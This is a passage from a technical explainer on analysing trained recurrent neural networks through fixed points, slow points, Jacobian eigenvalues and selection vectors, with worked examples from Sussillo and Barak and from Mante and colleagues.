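A local minimum of q that is not a fixed point usually arises in the third way, because that way requires only one special direction. The gradient can also vanish at a point that is not a minimum, so the second derivatives are needed to tell whether the point is one. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the same formulas hold with F(h) − h in place of the velocity and J − I in place of the Jacobian, where I is the identity matrix.

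### A saddle between two attractors

Sussillo and Barak demonstrate the search on a system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The first velocity is zero when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1, and the second is zero when x₂ = x₁/2, so the fixed points, where both are zero, are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1).

At the origin, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, which gives about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At (1, ½), the rows are (−1, 0) and (½, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1. The Jacobian at (−1, −½) is the same, so both outer points are attractors.

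The speed function is

q = ½[(1 − x₁²)²x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²]

At (0.5, 0.2) the velocity is (0.15, 0.05) and q is 0.0125. If the system runs from there, both variables increase and the state ends at the attractor (1, ½). Gradient descent on q from the same point ends at the saddle. The system's trajectory later passes close to (0.8, 0.33), and gradient descent from there ends at the attractor. States taken from a single run can therefore lead the optimizer to different fixed points, including one the run never reaches.

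A ridge separates the two bowls, and its lowest point is near (0.64, 0.23). The gradient of q vanishes there in the third way, with a velocity of about (0.14, 0.08). This point is not a minimum, because q decreases on both sides of the ridge.

### Slow points and ghosts

Trained networks often contain slow points, states that change so little that they are nearly fixed on the time scale of the task. A second example from Sussillo and Barak shows how a slow point can remain after a fixed point has disappeared:

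dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

A fixed point requires x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. With a = −0.3, there are two fixed points, a saddle at x₁ ≈ −0.05 and an attractor at x₁ ≈ 1.05. As a rises to zero, they approach each other and meet at (½, ½). When a is positive, there is no fixed point, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost.

The velocity at the ghost is (−a/2, −a/2), so q = a²/4. The Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). It maps (1, 1) to zero and (1, −1) to (−2, 2), so its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Sussillo and Barak give the second as −√2, which does not agree with their matrix. The velocity points along (1, 1), the direction with eigenvalue 0, so the gradient of q vanishes.

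Trajectories that approach the ghost converge on a common path at a rate of about 2 and then drift slowly along it. For small a, they take about 2π/√a time units to pass through, which is 63 for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. A ghost may work as well as a fixed point for a network that has to hold a value for 30 time units.

The one-unit memory from the first section also has a ghost when the input is just strong enough to remove its negative stable state. With an input of 0.54, the unit takes about 40 time units to cross zero, compared with about three for an input of 1, because its activity changes slowly near where the stable state used to be.

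At a small displacement δ from a slow point x_s, the velocity is approximately F(x_s) + Jδ. Sussillo and Barak consider this linearization useful when Jδ is larger than both the constant F(x_s) and the omitted quadratic term. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so the linearization is useful for sufficiently small displacements unless J maps them to zero. At a slow point that is not fixed, the displacement must be large enough for Jδ to exceed the constant but small enough for Jδ to exceed the quadratic term.

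For the ghost with a = 0.3, displacements along (1, −1) qualify if their length is between about 0.11 and 4, but those along (1, 1) never do, because Jδ is zero there. The linearization describes well how trajectories converge on the path. However, it gives a constant drift along the path, whereas the real system slows down as it approaches the ghost and speeds up again as it leaves.

### Choosing the input and the starting states

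Researchers who apply the method to a trained network must make several choices that affect the result. Many use Golub and Sussillo's *FixedPointFinder* (2018), a toolbox written for the machine-learning library TensorFlow and later extended to PyTorch. Yamaguti and Nakamura wrote their own search for *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026). They trained networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, each selected by a brief input pulse.

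Fixed points are defined only for a particular constant input, so the first step is to choose that input. With a constant input of 1, the one-unit memory has a single fixed point, at about 2.99, instead of its usual three. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for tasks with brief pulses because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. For a network that received a constant input specifying the frequency of a sine wave, they kept that input, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. Yamaguti and Nakamura used zero input and also switched off the noise, because their networks must sustain each rhythm after the pulse ends.

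If the input changes between stages of a task, each stage needs its own search. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) treated the four periods of a memory task as separate systems, each with constant input. Sussillo and Barak left continuously changing inputs as a possible extension.

The starting states for the minimizations usually come from the network's own trajectories while it performs the task. A grid over the state space would be too large, since even two values per axis would give 2^1000 points for a thousand units. Fixed points far from any state the network visits are also unlikely to explain its behaviour. Sussillo and Barak ran a 1,000-unit network trained on a memory task through every transition between its memory states and drew 600 starting states at random from these runs. The minimizations ended at 26 distinct fixed points.

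Yamaguti and Nakamura searched from only six starting states for each rhythm they analysed: the network's average activity during the rhythm and five small random perturbations of that average. The average is a sensible place to start for an oscillation because it tends to lie inside the loop that the state follows. All six searches ended at the same point, which suggests that no other fixed point is close by but reveals little about the rest of the state space.

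The search is less likely to miss a fixed point if it begins from more starting states. If one random start in a hundred leads to a particular fixed point, six independent starts have a 94 per cent chance of missing it, and 600 have about a 0.2 per cent chance. Even a large number of starts does not guarantee a complete list. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) presents a different kind of search that follows curves through state space.

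### Minimizing, filtering and merging

Almost any gradient-based optimizer can minimize q. Sussillo and Barak also gave theirs approximate second derivatives, the matrix JᵀJ, which omits a term proportional to the velocity and so is exact at a fixed point. Yamaguti and Nakamura used L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients. Convergence can be slow near a line or plane attractor, where q is almost flat in some directions and steep in others.

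The optimizer never brings q to exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how small q must be. For two of their tasks, Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰. That q corresponds to a speed of about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. For a third task, in which the network had to output the average of the last two input pulses, the best two points had q values of about 10⁻²¹. They acknowledge that these points might be ghosts, but call them fixed points because the difference has no practical consequence. At the speed corresponding to that q, the state would need roughly 700 years to move one unit.

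Slow points need a looser cutoff, which depends on how long the task lasts. In the averaging task, Sussillo and Barak collected slow points with cutoffs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, stopping each minimization once q fell below the chosen value. The loosest cutoff allows a speed of 0.014 per second, which could add up to a distance of 0.4 over a 30-second trial, so some of these states may drift noticeably during the task. They used a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ when they replaced the network with a series of linear systems, one for each slow point. A stricter cutoff would have made each linear system more accurate, but the points would have covered less of the region in which the network operates.

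Cutoffs from different papers are not directly comparable. Yamaguti and Nakamura accepted points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, but they left out the factor ½ and measured the change per one-millisecond step. Their units began training with a time constant of 50 steps. For such a unit, their cutoff corresponds to a q of about 10⁻⁷ if time is measured in time constants, as in Sussillo and Barak. The difference in scale mattered little, because the points they found had q below 10⁻¹⁸ on their own scale.

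Cutoffs also come from software defaults. rnntoolkit, a later package that also contains a tool called FixedPointFinder, sets the tolerance for q to 10⁻¹² and stops after 5,000 iterations. The canns package has the same defaults. By default, rnntoolkit calculates in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. A q of 10⁻¹² corresponds to a speed of about one millionth, so a much stricter tolerance would run into rounding errors.

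Jamkhandi and colleagues used a modified version of Golub and Sussillo's toolbox to find fixed points. They set the tolerance at 10⁻¹⁵ for models of a simulated task and at 10⁻⁹, a million times looser, for models fitted to recordings from monkey motor cortex.

Searches from different starting points often reach the same fixed point, so the next step is to merge duplicates. Yamaguti and Nakamura grouped the solutions by the distance between them, and rnntoolkit has a default threshold of 0.001. Whether such a threshold works depends on the Jacobian J. Near a fixed point, a search that stops at a given q can be off by up to √(2q)/s, where s is the smallest factor by which J stretches any displacement. For the saddle in the two-variable example, s is about 0.34, so a q of 10⁻¹² puts the solution within about 0.000004 of the true point. If s is 0.001, as it might be along an approximate line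 attractor, the error at the same q can reach 0.0014, which is more than the default threshold, so two solutions for the same point may be counted as different points.

A line attractor is a continuous set of slow states, so the number of points left after merging depends on the number of starts and the merging threshold, and means little. The shape that the points form and how q varies along it are more informative.

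Some packages also remove outlying points. rnntoolkit filters out distance outliers by default, and renn includes a function that drops any point without a neighbour within a chosen distance. Dropping isolated points can remove solutions in regions the network never visits, but it can also remove a real saddle that only one search reached. Filtering by distance from the network's trajectories would be safer.

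### Eigenvalues as growth rates and time scales

The last step is to compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and sort its eigenvalues. The number of unstable directions distinguishes attractors, which have none, from saddles, which have at least one. Eigenvalues near zero, or near one in a network that updates in discrete steps, correspond to directions along which the network could hold a value. Most eigenvalues of a trained network typically belong to patterns that decay quickly, so the analysis can focus on the few patterns that decay slowly or grow.

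A continuous-time eigenvalue with a real part of −0.5 has a time constant of 1/0.5 = 2 time units, the time a displacement takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. For a discrete eigenvalue μ with a magnitude below one, the time constant is the memory length from the first section, −1/ln|μ| steps, or about 100 steps for a magnitude of 0.99. Small errors in the magnitude matter when it is close to one, because 0.98 gives about 50 steps and 0.995 about 200. Converting steps into seconds also requires the duration of each step.

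A complex eigenvalue also gives a frequency of oscillation around the fixed point. Yamaguti and Nakamura examined a network while it produced its beta rhythm, which they define as 14 to 29 hertz. At the fixed point, one pair of eigenvalues had a magnitude of 1.008 and an angle of about 0.174 radians. A small disturbance therefore circles the point once every 36 steps, or 27.7 times per second, and doubles in size about every 87 steps. For the faster gamma rhythm, the corresponding pair had a magnitude of 1.011 and a frequency of 34.4 hertz.

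When the network ran freely, its rhythms peaked at 26.6 and 32.0 hertz. Linearization predicted frequencies about 4 and 7 per cent too high, which is a good result for a method that describes small oscillations around the fixed point, not the full-sized ones the network settles into. The result comes from one of 20 trained networks, chosen because largely the same units took part in both rhythms.

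In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained networks on working-memory tasks, with connections constrained by brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia. They took a lower q and a smaller maximum eigenvalue during the memory delay as signs of a more stable state. The eigenvalue is better evidence of stability than q, because q is also zero at a saddle, which is unstable. But if the network has to remember a continuous value, a smaller eigenvalue along the direction that encodes the value means the memory fades sooner.

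### Left and right eigenvectors

Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors with different meanings. The right eigenvector r satisfies Jr = λr and gives the pattern of activity that grows or shrinks at the rate λ. The left eigenvector l satisfies lᵀJ = λlᵀ and gives the sensitivity of that pattern to a disturbance. If each pair is scaled so that lᵀr = 1, and J has a full set of eigenvectors, a displacement δ(0) develops as

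δ(t) = Σ_i r_i·e^(λ_i t)·(l_iᵀδ(0))

The factor in brackets measures how much of pattern i the displacement contains. If J is symmetric, the left and right eigenvectors point in the same direction, but the connections of a trained network are rarely symmetric.

At the saddle in the two-variable example, the growing pattern has the right eigenvector (1, 0.37), so x₂ changes by 0.37 for every unit of change in x₁ as the state leaves the saddle. The left eigenvector is (0.79, 0.58), which means that a push on x₂ is 73 per cent as effective as an equal push on x₁ in starting this growth.

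Suppose a disturbance moves the state from the saddle to (0.1, −0.15). Multiplying by the left eigenvector gives 0.079 − 0.087 = −0.008. The growing pattern is therefore negative at first and carries the state to (−1, −½), even though x₁ starts positive. Using the right eigenvector instead would give +0.045 and predict the wrong attractor.

The same calculation applies to the inputs of a network that moves in steps. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, use two Jacobians, one for the state and one for the input:

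Δh(t) ≈ J_rec·Δh(t−1) + J_inp·Δx(t)

Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, and Δx is the input's deviation from its constant value. An input first produces the displacement J_inp·Δx. Multiplying this displacement by a left eigenvector of J_rec gives the input's effect on the corresponding pattern, and each later step multiplies that effect by that pattern's eigenvalue. A large input can have almost no lasting effect if the displacement it produces is orthogonal to the left eigenvectors of all the slow patterns.

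In a network with many fixed points, the researcher also has to decide which one to use at a given moment. In their linear replacement for the averaging network, Sussillo and Barak used the slow point closest to the current state. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) list this choice as one of the method's main difficulties.

### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues describe how a disturbance behaves in the long run. Even at an attractor, a disturbance can grow before it decays, but only if the Jacobian is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors.

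The attractor at (1, ½) has a non-normal Jacobian, with rows (−1, 0) and (½, −1). If x₁ is displaced by 0.1, the displacement decays as 0.1·e^(−t). Although x₂ was not displaced, it departs from its resting value by 0.05·t·e^(−t), which peaks at 0.018 after one time unit and then decays to zero. The total displacement shrinks throughout because x₁ influences x₂ only weakly.

If that influence rises from ½ to 10, both eigenvalues are still −1. The same displacement of 0.1 now moves x₂ as far as 0.37 from the fixed point before it returns, and the total displacement stays above its initial size for about 3.6 time units. From the eigenvalues alone, one would expect it to have fallen to 3 per cent of that size by then.

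If any eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive, some displacements grow at first. In this example the largest eigenvalue is −1 + k/2, where k is the influence of x₁ on x₂, so displacements can grow only if k is above 2.

Non-normality can also make the eigenvalues sensitive to small changes in the connections. With k = 10, adding a weak connection of strength 0.1 from x₂ back to x₁ changes the eigenvalues from −1 and −1 to 0 and −2. The system can then hold a value indefinitely, whereas without this connection its activity decays within a few time units.

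## What did the method show in the first networks it was applied to?

Sussillo and Barak trained one network to store three bits, another to produce sine waves and a third to average pairs of numbers, then tried the method on each. The largest network has a million recurrent connections, so describing it with a few dozen points would simplify it greatly. To count as an explanation, the description must also predict how the network responds to new inputs.

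### Three bits in a thousand units

The 3-bit flip-flop task has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its matching input, regardless of pulses on the other two. The outputs can form 2³ = 8 combinations, so the network needs eight memory states.

Sussillo and Barak started with 1,000 units with random connections J and trained only the output weights W, using the FORCE algorithm. The outputs feed back into the network through fixed weights W_FB, so the effective connection matrix is J + W_FB·W. Training therefore adjusted 3,000 numbers and changed the connection matrix by a sum of three outer products. The procedure did not specify where the fixed points should be.

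The search found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory, 16 are saddles with one unstable direction, and two have four unstable directions each.

Three unconnected copies of the one-unit memory from the first section would also solve the task. They would have 27 fixed points arranged like a cube: eight attractors at the corners, a saddle with one unstable direction on each of the 12 edges, a saddle with two on each of the six faces, and a repeller with three in the centre. The trained network has the same eight corners but 16 saddles with one unstable direction instead of 12, and some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them. It also has two fixed points with four unstable directions, which the cube lacks. Trajectories leaving these points appear to connect three memory states, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

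To find out what the saddles do, they studied one of the 24 possible one-bit transitions, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They increased the size of the pulse on the first input in small steps from 0 to 1, although the task uses only full-sized pulses. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory. Beyond a certain pulse size, the trajectory went to the new memory instead.

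The linearized dynamics explain this. A pulse flips the bit if it changes the sign of the state's displacement along the saddle's unstable direction. A pulse close to the critical size should also produce a slow response, because it leaves the state with only a small displacement in that direction. A displacement ten times smaller takes an extra 2.3/λ time units to grow to the same size, where λ is the unstable eigenvalue.

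The experiment is good evidence that the saddle controls this transition, because the network had not been trained on the intermediate pulses, but it covers only one transition. A harder test would be to calculate the critical pulse size from the saddle's left eigenvector before running the network.

This network's way of storing its bits need not be the only one. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that several other types of network also form eight attractors with saddles between them. But in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues gradually changed the weights of a trained flip-flop network until its eight fixed points disappeared, while its outputs stayed almost the same.

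### Explaining a network's mistakes

An explanation of how a network works is hard to test when the network makes almost no errors, because many different mechanisms would produce the same correct outputs. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) used fixed points to explain the errors of 500-unit networks trained on a two-bit version of the task.

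The researchers found the attractors by minimizing q. Around each attractor, they laid out a grid of states along the directions that input pulses push the network, then ran the network without input from each one. This showed how far the state must move from one attractor before the network settles at another, and how much of the surrounding space leads there. They drew the result as a graph, with attractors as nodes and possible switches between them as weighted arrows.

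One network had six attractors where the task needs four. Around step 13,200 of a test run, its outputs should both have been −1 but were visibly wrong. Ceni and colleagues traced the error to an easy route in the graph from the correct attractor to one of the extra ones, where the outputs are −0.84 and −0.40. The average error over the whole run was too small to reveal the extra attractors.

Two networks did equally well in training, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, but differed in how much noise they tolerated. One network's graph contained switches that the task never requires, and the routes out of some attractors were unbalanced. Its performance broke down when the noise in its units reached a standard deviation of 0.08. The other network had neither fault and kept working until the noise reached 0.14. One would predict this difference from the graphs, but two networks are too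 few to show how reliable such predictions are.

The experiment also shows that plotting only the main principal components can hide how a network switches between attractors. The attractors lay almost exactly in a plane, and the state spent most of its time near it, but the input switched the state between attractors by pushing it out of the plane. A plot of the plane alone would not have shown this movement. Sussillo and Barak had met the same problem in their pulse-size experiment and added the input direction to their plot.

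### A fixed point inside every oscillation

The second network has 200 units and one input, whose constant value sets which of 51 sine waves the network should produce. The target frequencies run from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second in steps of 0.01, so a cycle lasts between about 10 and 63 seconds. Sussillo and Barak trained all of this network's weights with Hessian-free optimization, which uses the curvature of the error.

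For each of the 51 input values, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state follows, even though an oscillating network never comes to rest. For the four slowest waves, it also found a second fixed point outside the loop. Sussillo and Barak set this second point aside because the central point behaved like those of the other 47 waves.

At each central point, the Jacobian has one pair of complex eigenvalues with a positive real part, and the other 198 directions are stable. The state therefore spirals outward in a plane. The imaginary part of the pair gives the spiral's frequency, which agreed closely with the target frequency for all 51 inputs. The input sets the frequency by changing the fixed point and the eigenvalues there.

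The agreement is surprising because the loops run far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak compared the terms in the Taylor expansion and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on every loop. A quadratic term up to half the size of the linear one could still cause a sizeable error.

A simple oscillator shows how the frequency can nevertheless come out right. Let r be the distance from the fixed point and θ the angle around it, with

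dr/dt = (μ − r²)·r

dθ/dt = ω + b·r²

The eigenvalues at the fixed point are μ ± iω. The state spirals outward until its distance r from the fixed point reaches √μ, then circles at the frequency ω + bμ. With μ = 0.04, ω = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the final frequency is 0.32, compared with the 0.30 predicted by linearization. The prediction is more accurate when the growth rate μ is smaller, and Sussillo and Barak describe the instability in their network as slight.

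Linearization leaves out the r² term, the only term that stops the growth, so the linear system would spiral outward forever and can't predict the size of the loop. Marraffa and colleagues included the missing terms for a 100-unit sine generator, which again had a fixed point with one complex pair of unstable eigenvalues. They found a curved two-dimensional surface that contains the oscillation, and used third-order polynomials to describe the surface and sixth-order polynomials to describe the motion on it.

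### Two numbers on a plane

The third network has 100 units and must output the average of the last two pulses it received. Each pulse lasts one second and has a random value between −1 and 1, and the next one follows 5 to 30 seconds later. A second input signals when a pulse is present, because a pulse of zero would otherwise look like no pulse.

The network has to store the values of the last two pulses, because their average alone is not enough to compute the next average. Suppose the last pulse was 0.6 and the one before it −0.2, which gives an average of 0.2. If the next pulse is 0.4, the new average is 0.5. If the last two pulses had both been 0.2, the average would also have been 0.2, but the same new pulse would have brought it to 0.3. At each pulse, the network must move the latest value into the place of the older one and store the new value.

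The trained network has an approximate plane attractor for this memory. An exact one, which an engineer might build, is a two-dimensional version of a line attractor in which every state is a fixed point. In the trained network, Sussillo and Barak found a surface of slow points, each with two eigenvalues close to zero and 98 directions along which perturbations decay quickly. They counted only two points on the surface as true fixed points, one that attracts from all directions and one that repels along one direction within the surface.

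In runs of 1,000 seconds without input, the state drifted slowly over the surface in a pattern organized by these two points. The drift changes the stored numbers over that time, but hardly affects them in the 30 seconds or less between pulses. The network's mean squared error on the task was about 10⁻⁷.

### Replacing the network with linear systems

If the slow points and their Jacobians explain the network, they should be enough to calculate its behaviour without the original equations. Sussillo and Barak tested this with 2,000 slow points from the surface. At each step, they used the linearization at the slow point closest to the current state to calculate a velocity, then moved the state a short way at that velocity.

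The one-unit memory has fixed points at 0 and 1.915, which give the linear systems dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −0.83(x − 1.915). The linear version switches between them at the halfway point, about 0.96. Starting from x = 0.1, it reaches that point after about 2.3 time units, while the real unit takes about 2.6. Both then settle at 1.915.

For the averaging network, Sussillo and Barak gave each test run a random pulse and let the original network process it for one second. They then ran both the original network and its linear version from the resulting state for 20 seconds and compared the two numbers each had stored. The mean squared difference was 0.0067 for the new pulse value and 0.074 for the value that had to move into the older place, which correspond to typical differences of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses between −1 and 1.

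The linear systems thus reproduce the storing of the new value well but the shifting of the old one only roughly. Sussillo and Barak used the original network for the pulse itself because the pulse was so strong. The test supports their account of how the state settles after a pulse, but provides less evidence about how the pulse moves it.

Marraffa and colleagues object that linearization is valid only around true fixed points. The averaging network shows that linear systems at slow points can still be useful over 20 seconds, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be useful in another network.

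Later attempts had difficulty with longer calculations. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, found that errors accumulated until the linear trajectories diverged from the network's. For ordinary trained networks, they therefore predicted only one step at a time, each time from the network's true state. Their version of the flip-flop task was also harder for a linear replacement, because each input carried a pulse at two-thirds of the time steps, whereas in the averaging test no further pulse arrived during the 20 seconds.

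Smith and colleagues obtained a better replacement by training the network and its linear version together. An additional network learned to choose the point to linearize around, and the training penalized differences between the two versions. The linear version could then run whole trials on its own with much less error than the one-step predictions.

But joint training also changed the mechanism. An ordinary network of the same type had attractors at the corners of the cube and saddles between them. The jointly trained network relied on eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues close to one. At each of these points, the left eigenvectors of the slowest patterns responded almost only to the three pulses that would flip a bit. The same solution appeared when joint training started from the weights of an ordinary network. The accurate linear version therefore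 explains the jointly trained network but can't be taken to explain the ordinary one.

### Adding noise to the weights

A plane attractor depends on precise weights, so the slow surface might have been specific to one finely tuned network. To test this, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the averaging network's recurrent weights, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. They made 50 altered networks at each noise level and tested each network on 1,000 examples.

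In the one altered network examined closely, which had noise of 0.006, the output drifted between pulses. The surface of slow points was still in about the same place, but q was higher everywhere on it, and a new fixed point had appeared away from the surface. At this noise level, the mean squared error still averaged below 0.01, which means a typical error below 0.1.

The drift is about as large as the linear theory suggests. If the left and right eigenvectors of a slow pattern point the same way, noise of 0.006 typically shifts its eigenvalue by up to 0.006. Over 30 seconds, a shift of that size makes a stored value shrink by about 16 per cent or grow by about 20 per cent. The method can therefore find the memory in a damaged network and show why the memory has become worse.

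Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems. They expected this to depend on the task, because the task and its inputs influence how many dimensions the activity occupies. The averaging task requires the network to store two numbers, and 2,000 slow points cover a two-dimensional surface with about 45 points in each direction. If a task required five numbers, covering the space at the same spacing would take about 180 million points.

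## How can a network use one input and ignore another?

In the tasks of the last section, every input mattered on every trial. But animals often have to respond to one property of what they see and ignore another, and which property matters can change within seconds. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied this ability in monkeys and in a trained network in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), and used fixed points to explain how the network does it. Their study extended the dynamical view from movement control to research on decisions.

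### Judging the same dots by motion or colour

Two rhesus monkeys, A and F, watched a cloud of dots for 750 milliseconds. The prevailing motion was either left or right, and most of the dots were either red or green. The shape and colour of the point on which the monkey fixed its gaze indicated whether to judge motion or colour. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets. The correct target matched the dots' main direction in the motion context and their main colour in the colour context, so the same dots could require opposite responses.

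The team varied the strength of both signals from trial to trial. For monkey A, the average motion strengths were 5, 15 and 50 per cent, and the average colour strengths were 6, 18 and 50 per cent. With two directions and two colours, this gives 36 combinations in each context. Over 163,187 trials with monkey A and 123,550 with monkey F, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant signal and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

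Many studies of attention suggested that the brain weakens irrelevant signals in sensory areas, before they reach decision-making areas. To test this, the team recorded neural activity in the prefrontal cortex, in and around the frontal eye field, which helps to select and carry out eye movements. If early filtering explained the monkeys' behaviour, these recordings should have shown little trace of irrelevant motion.

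The data came from 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units, each a mixture of several neurons. The team recorded most of them in separate sessions, averaged each unit's firing over trials of the same kind, and combined the averages as if all the units had been active together. This is enough to show the population's average path, but not how the neurons varied together on a single trial.

### Separating what single neurons mix

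The firing of a typical neuron depended on the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Some neurons responded to only one of the four variables, but they did not form a separate group.

Mixing makes single neurons hard to interpret, but a population can still represent the variables separately. Suppose one neuron's firing changes by c + m and another's by c − m, where c depends on the choice and m on the motion. Neither neuron alone reveals the choice, but half the sum of the two changes is c and half their difference is m. Choice and motion thus correspond to different directions in state space, even though each neuron responds to both.

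The team looked for such directions in the recordings with a method it called targeted dimensionality reduction:

1. Apply PCA to the averaged responses and keep the first 12 components, which removes much of the noise.
2. For each unit, use linear regression to estimate how its firing rate depends on choice, motion, colour and context. The coefficients for one variable, one per unit, form a direction in state space.
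3. Keep only the part of each direction that lies within the 12 components, and make the four directions orthogonal.

The last step puts the axes in the plots at right angles whatever the data look like, so the coefficients from before that step are better evidence that the variables are separate. In monkey A, no correlation between the coefficients for two different variables was larger than 0.26. The trajectories were also reliable. When the team randomly split the trials into two halves, the trajectories from one half explained 94 per cent of the variance in the other, in both monkeys.

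While the dots were visible, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. Motion and colour also pushed it sideways along their own axes, further for stronger signals, so the trajectories formed arcs. By the time the dots disappeared, the state had returned close to the choice axis but kept its position along it. This is consistent with the position along the choice axis holding the accumulated evidence and the sideways displacement reflecting the evidence at each moment.

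In monkey A, the prefrontal cortex still carried the irrelevant signal. Strong motion hardly affected the choice in the colour context, yet it displaced the neural state more than medium motion did in the motion context, where medium motion greatly affected the choice. The size of the signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore can't by itself determine whether it influences the decision.

Two other explanations are that the irrelevant signal enters the network, but either the motion signal or the choice axis changes direction with the context, so that motion pushes activity along the choice axis only when motion is relevant. Mante and colleagues found little sign of either change, since all three axes pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts. Context mainly shifted the trajectories to another part of state space.

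Monkey F's motion signals behaved like monkey A's, but its colour signal produced nearly the same pattern of activity as a choice, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of coefficients. Early filtering would produce this pattern. The team could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour in this monkey, so the evidence against early filtering comes from motion in both monkeys and colour in monkey A only.

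### Two lines of fixed points

In the recordings, the same input moved the population along a fixed choice axis in one context but not in the other. To find a mechanism that could produce this effect, the team trained an RNN on a version of the task. Every unit received noisy motion and colour inputs and two context inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0. The output had to be +1 or −1 at the end of the trial, depending on the relevant evidence. The context inputs did not change the strength of the sensory inputs, so the design ruled out early filtering.

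The trained network's trajectories resembled the monkeys', but its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the inputs did. The monkeys' signals faded while the dots were still on the screen.

The researchers then searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off and the context input on. In each context they found a row of fixed points along the choice direction, with an attractor at each end, one for each possible output. At each point between them, one eigenvalue was close to zero and all the others had strongly negative real parts. The row is therefore an approximate line attractor, though some researchers prefer to describe it as a slow manifold. Each context has its own line, and only one exists at a time.

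To see how the network selects an input, the researchers placed it at a fixed point, applied a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour, and let the state relax. A motion pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state relaxed, it moved further in the same direction if motion was relevant, and went back if it was not. The network's own dynamics therefore select the input after it has arrived.

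### The selection vector

The lasting effect of a pulse follows from the linearized dynamics around the fixed point, dr/dt = Mr, where r is the displacement from that point. By the formula given earlier, the amount of each pattern in a displacement is proportional to the dot product of the displacement with that pattern's left eigenvector. After a pulse i, all the patterns decay except the one with eigenvalue zero. This pattern has a right eigenvector ρ, which points along the line, and a left eigenvector s, again scaled so that s·ρ = 1. The displacement ends at (s·i)ρ, so the pulse moves the state along the line by the dot product of i and s. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector.

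Two variables are enough to build a selector. Let

dr₁/dt = a·r₂

dr₂/dt = −r₂

so that M has the rows (0, a) and (0, −1). Every state with r₂ = 0 is a fixed point, which makes the r₁ axis a line attractor with ρ = (1, 0). The left eigenvector is (1, a), because multiplying it by M gives (0, a − a) = (0, 0). Let a motion pulse be (1, 1) and a colour pulse (1, −1).

Both pulses immediately move the state by 1 along the line. With a = 1, the state then rises to 1.63 after one time unit and settles at 2 if the pulse was motion, but falls to 0.37 and settles at 0 if it was colour. With a = −1, the results are reversed, so the state settles at 0 after the motion pulse and at 2 after the colour pulse. The inputs and the line are the same in both cases, and only the selection vector changes, from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

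The system also adds up a series of pulses. Suppose it receives two motion pulses to the right, one to the left, and three negative colour pulses. It ends at 2, the sum of the motion evidence, when a = 1, and at −6, the sum of the colour evidence, when a = −1.

If a were zero, the selection vector would be (1, 0), the same direction as the line, and both inputs would count equally. A network with fixed inputs and a fixed line can select one input over the other only if the left and right eigenvectors differ in at least one context, which requires the non-normal dynamics described earlier.

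A trained network's weights stay the same when the context changes, but the context input can still change the effective connection a through the nonlinearity of the units. Suppose r₂ excites r₁ through one fast intermediate unit and inhibits it through another. A context input that drives the inhibitory unit to the flat part of its tanh curve blocks that path and leaves a near 1. If the input blocks the excitatory path instead, a is near −1.

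In the trained network, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one at every fixed point along each line. The linear approximation also predicted the response to pulses well. The researchers trained other versions that integrated imperfectly, for example because the middle of the line was unstable, and concluded that selection does not depend on perfect integration.

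### Changing the input instead

The analysis shows how one trained network selects its input, but the monkeys' brains may do it differently. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, with Mante and Sussillo among the authors, start from the product s·i and ask what could make it larger when an input is relevant. Writing Δ for the difference between the contexts and a bar for the average over them, they obtain

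Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

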